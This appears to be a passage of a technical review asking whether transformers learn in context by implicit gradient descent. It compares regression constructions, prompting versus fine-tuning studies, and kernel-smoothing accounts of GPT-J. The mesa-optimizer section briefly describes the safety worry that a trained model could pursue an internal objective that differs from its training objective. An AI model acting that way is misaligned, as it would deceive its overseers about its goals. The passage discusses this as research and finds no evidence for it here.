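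Attacks on the outputs alone reveal more, because gradient descent and Newton's iteration with fixed settings both make predictions that are linear in the example outputs. A large enough change to one output can therefore force almost any prediction. In an eight-layer GPT-2-style network, Anwar and colleagues generally had to change several outputs to get close to their target prediction. So far outside the training range, the network does not seem to behave like either solver in its textbook form, though the rescaling of tokens could also limit the effect of one extreme output.

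They also compared the networks with exact least squares, and the difference between the two grew as the target moved further from the correct answer. Gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to least squares, so this difference is not evidence for one over the other.

Attacks transferred well between three- or six-layer networks that differed only in their random seed, but less and less well as the networks got larger. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large networks with the same architecture and training may learn different algorithms. They caution that the networks might instead implement one algorithm with different weights, which a test of behaviour alone cannot rule out. If the algorithms differ, finding Newton's method in one large network would not show what another has learned.

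## Do pretrained language models learn this way?

The networks in the previous section were trained only on regression prompts. A language model trains on ordinary text, and it learns to use examples in a prompt as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. Its prompts also have no known kernel matrix and usually no formula for the right answer, so researchers cannot easily compare its layers with the steps of a solver. Several groups have instead compared prompting a model with examples to fine-tuning it (training its weights further) on the same examples.

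### Attention to examples as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the most direct claim, that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning. Their argument starts from an attention layer without softmax. Let k_i and v_i be the key and value vectors of token i, and let q be the query vector of the token that produces the answer. The layer's output is a sum over all earlier tokens, which they split into the tokens of the query text and the tokens of the examples:

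Σ_text v_i (k_i·q) + Σ_examples v_i (k_i·q) = (W_0 + ΔW) q,

with W_0 = Σ_text v_i k_i^T and ΔW = Σ_examples v_i k_i^T.

W_0 is the matrix the layer would apply if the prompt had no examples, so the examples have the same effect as adding ΔW to it. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the v_i (see the background section). Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients".

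Linear attention can be rewritten as a weight update, but that doesn't make the update a gradient step on any useful loss. In a gradient step for regression, the vector that multiplies k_i^T is a residual, while in linear attention it is whatever the value matrix produces. The rewriting holds for every prompt and all weights, including random weights with which the model cannot learn from examples.

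It is always possible to invent a loss whose gradient is −ΔW, such as

L(W) = −Σ_examples v_i · (W k_i).

This loss is linear in W, so it has no minimum. For an example with key 1 and value 2, gradient steps of size 1 take W from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. On the squared error with target 2, steps of size 0.5 take W from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. Repeated updates approach a regression solution only if the values shrink as the fit improves, and nothing in the algebra implies that they do.

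### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests on measurements. Dai and colleagues tested two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks with up to 32 examples per prompt. They compared putting the examples in the prompt with fine-tuning only the key and value matrices, taking one gradient step per example in the same order. The smaller model's average accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

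Prompting corrected 86% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. Dai and colleagues also measured how each method changed the outputs of the attention layers. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. With prompting, the attention scores within the query text were closer to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original.

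These similarities are low for two procedures that are supposed to be the same. Random changes are also a weak baseline. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that a random change usually makes a model worse, while two changes that both improve its predictions may resemble each other regardless of what produced them.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues added a decaying average of recent value vectors to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six prompting tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language modelling, so the gradient descent interpretation isn't needed to explain the improvement.

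Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes. With that scaling, two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as the original output, can score 0.25, which is higher than either reported average. Without the scaling, the model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

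They also ran the test on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Across five of the tasks, the attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.09 in both the pretrained and the untrained model. A corrected measure of changes in the attention scores was higher for the pretrained model (0.22) than for the untrained one (0.15). So Deutch and colleagues' statement that untrained models score at least as well holds for the attention outputs but not the attention scores.

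Fine-tuning also differs from prompting in that the update to a layer depends on gradients passed back from later layers, while a layer processing a prompt can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues tested a form of gradient descent without this mismatch, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and updates its weights to improve it. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. They caution that the new updates were also much larger, which may account for some of the increase.

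Their results count against what they call the strong correspondence, in which prompting imitates gradient descent on the language model's own weights. The constructions in earlier sections instead perform gradient descent on a small regression model, and no information has to flow backwards. A language model could do this without resembling a fine-tuned copy of itself.

### Objections from real models

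Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that neither the constructions nor the trained regression networks show that ordinary pretraining produces weights that perform gradient descent on every task. The constructions prove only that some transformer weights do so on a given task. The regression networks are limited evidence about ordinary pretraining because their training rewarded them directly for learning from examples of one narrow kind.

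Some of their other objections concern the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rotating all the token vectors, and the weights with them, gives a network that does the same computation with hardly any zeros.

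Shen and colleagues also found that the weights of another model, GPT-J, kept changing late in training while its ability to use examples stayed about the same. But different weights can implement the same gradient step, because the step depends only on the products of the attention matrices. They also asked how a model could set the factor η/n for prompts of different lengths. This problem is more serious for linear attention, which has to store one value, than for softmax attention, which makes part of the adjustment through its denominator.

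Shen and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that if in-context learning were equivalent to gradient descent, the two would be equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on a news classification task with eight examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across orders with prompting than with fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used small batches.

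Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. The causal mask also answers the argument, because it makes even the idealised gradient descent layers converge to a prediction that depends on the order of the examples. The argument therefore rules out gradient descent on all the examples together, but not every form of it. The experiment is also a poor test of a single pass, because the fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes and became less sensitive to order over time.

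Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next words the two methods had in common. Prompting was generally more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt also changed the top ten words less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

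Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

With one example, at least one fine-tuning setting came close to the accuracy of prompting on each task, but the best setting differed between tasks and the predicted probabilities still did not match. The gap in performance changed little across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest ones.

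The results are strong evidence that a prompt does not have the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. Models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also shared few of their top words, so a low overlap with prompting could be due to either different settings or a different algorithm.

To test for a smaller model inside the network, Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle or near the end, but the gaps remained. Fine-tuning a value matrix is only a rough substitute for von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where the learning happens in the tokens. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models and that a claim covering every task may be too strong a target.

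### Exact rewritings for softmax and MLPs

Dai and colleagues dropped the softmax. Later work restores it by writing the exponential score as an inner product of features, exp(k·q) = φ(k)·φ(q). *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) suggests random features of the form

exp(w·x − ‖x‖²/2).

If w is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the average product of this feature for k and for q is exactly exp(k·q). Averaging the product over many random draws of w therefore approximates the softmax numerator. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a theorem, based on the same idea, that the output of a softmax layer equals the prediction of a model Wφ(x) after one gradient step.

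This answers the objection that the rewriting works only for linear attention, but it does not identify a task that the layer solves. The linear loss invented earlier also works here, with φ(k_i) in place of k_i, and it again fits any weights. Dragutinović and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the loss in advance, but their networks were small and trained for that task.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, move the implicit update from the attention layer to the MLP that follows it. Let a be the attention output at the query without the examples, a_C the output with them, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. In a block without residual connections, adding

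ΔW = W (a_C − a) a^T / ‖a‖²

to W has exactly the same effect as the examples, because (W + ΔW)a = W a_C. The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is a single product of a column and a row. It is also the smallest change to W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that gives the MLP the same input to its later computations.

Suppose W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 2). Then ΔW = [0, 0; 2, 0], and W + ΔW maps (1, 0) to (1, 2). For another query with a = (0, 1), the same ΔW has no effect, even though the examples might change the attention output for that query too. Each query therefore needs its own update, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

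If examples enter the prompt one token at a time, the successive updates can also be written as gradient steps. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this result is purely algebraic, since any sequence of additions can be written that way. The formula holds for untrained networks, for prompts without a task and for recurrent networks. With linear attention and suitable weights, the updates add up to one gradient step on least squares, but this again proves only that such weights exist.

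Dherin and colleagues experimented on small transformers trained on linear regression. The updates from the prompt and those from fine-tuning the MLP reduced the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. They also fitted one shared update to as many as 100 queries. As the number of queries grew, this update became nearly as accurate as the full prompt on new queries. A fixed weight change can therefore approximate a regression prompt, but these experiments do not show that this holds for language models.

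*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends this work to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with scores, which language models can use to improve their next answer. It proves that suitable attention weights can combine the answers in proportion to their scores, similar to how REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, weights its updates. The match covers only the direction in which the model's internal state moves and is exact only under simplifying conditions, so it does not establish that pretrained models compute a policy gradient.

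### GPT-J as a kernel smoother

A different line of evidence comes from *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compares a language model's predictions with a formula that uses the model's attention weights. The paper starts with a theorem about text generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and determines the next word. Under the theorem, as the number of examples grows, the ideal prediction approaches a kernel-smoothed average of the example labels, apart from an error that depends on how much the task differs from the pretraining text.

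Despite the title, this is not the solution of a kernel regression problem, because nothing corrects for overlap between the examples. The kernel includes an inverse covariance matrix, but that matrix comes from the pretraining text, not the prompt. The proof also divides by n instead of by the total similarity, which gives the same form as a single preconditioned gradient step from zero.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads in 28 layers. For each head, they took the largest attention weight within each example, used these weights to average the example labels, and chose the label with the most weight. The table gives the results for the head that best matched GPT-J on each task.

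| Task | Head agrees with GPT-J | GPT-J's accuracy | Head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 83.6% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Tweets: hate | 76.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Tweets: irony | 73.2% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| Tweets: offensive | 76.8% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| MNLI (inference) | 62.8% | 38.3% | 97.4% |

Some of these numbers are doubtful. On MNLI, a head with 97.4% accuracy and a model with 38.3% accuracy can agree on at most 41% of the same queries, not 62.8%. For SST-2, Han and colleagues elsewhere give 89.2% for the agreement and 89.6% for GPT-J's accuracy.

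Choosing the best of 448 heads for each task also makes the agreement look better. With one head for all tasks, agreement ranged from 62% to 82%. Still, the heads that matched best were in neighbouring middle layers, and they tended to attend to examples for which GPT-J made similar next-word predictions. Attention also concentrated on the label tokens. These patterns are reasonable evidence that some heads collect labels from similar examples, but they do not establish that GPT-J's final answer depends on those heads.

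Repeating an example would help distinguish smoothing from regression. If two examples with different labels are equally similar to the query, smoothing gives each label half the weight. Adding two more copies of the first example raises its label's share to three-quarters under smoothing but does not change the prediction from kernel interpolation.

Neither method explains all of the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues note that smoothing should ignore the order of the examples, and that language models often perform well even with random labels. Smoothing or regression that relied only on the labels in the prompt would fail if those labels were random. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may use the examples partly to identify a task they learned in pretraining.

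### Mesa-optimizers

Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for a trained model that itself runs an optimisation procedure. Ordinary training is the outer, or base, optimizer, which searches for good network weights. In their regression experiments, the trained network then fits a second model to the examples in each prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches possible outputs or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Safety researchers worry that this internal objective could differ from the training objective, so that a model might perform well in training but optimize for something else afterwards.

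Commenters on a forum post about the result, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, disagreed over whether it shows mesa-optimization. davidad called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". nostalgebraist replied that the layers contain no general method for optimizing and only happen to match the gradient step for one loss. If that were enough, one could call any program an optimizer by choosing a function that its behaviour maximizes.

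The attention weights support this description. With residuals of 4 and 1, the layer gives the first example four times as much influence as the second, as gradient descent on squared error would. Gradient descent on absolute error would give them equal influence, and no change to the prompt could make the constructed layer do that. However, a program that can only solve least-squares problems still performs optimization in the usual sense. The disagreement is mostly about whether an optimizer must be able to change its objective.

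On either view, the objective here is to fit the examples in the prompt and does not include the predictions' effects on the world. The result makes it more plausible that training can produce an internal learning algorithm, which is one step in arguments about dangerous mesa-optimizers, but it is no evidence that such an algorithm would have harmful goals.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that the gradient descent account does not apply to GPT-style models, because a typical language prompt poses a different problem from the regression experiments. When a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany, the model has already learned the answer in pretraining. The examples only make clear that it should give the capital instead of, say, continuing with more questions. In the regression experiments, the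 task is always clear, and the network has to work out the unknown function from the prompt.

Two other objections in the post are that the clearest results depend on linear attention, and that von Oswald and colleagues had to introduce GD++, which has an extra adjustable number, to match deeper networks. The first is fair, but the second is somewhat weaker now that Lutz and colleagues have read a closely related rule directly from the weights of trained linear-attention networks.

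Transformers can run algorithms like gradient descent, and training on regression prompts often leads to something similar, but there is not yet enough evidence to say the same of pretrained language models. In the language models tested, prompting differs measurably from fine-tuning. These results don't rule out that some layers fit a small model to the examples, perhaps only on prompts with an unfamiliar pattern.

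When researchers train a separate linear read-out for each layer of a language model to predict the next word, the predictions improve with depth. Commenters on the post discussed this as a possible sign of step-by-step refinement, but the post's author replied that it would happen in any network whose later layers compute more useful features. A single read-out that worked equally well at every layer would be better evidence, because it would mean that the layers keep correcting one prediction in a fixed format. In practice, using one layer's read-out on another reduces accuracy slightly, and the reduction tends to grow with the distance between the layers.
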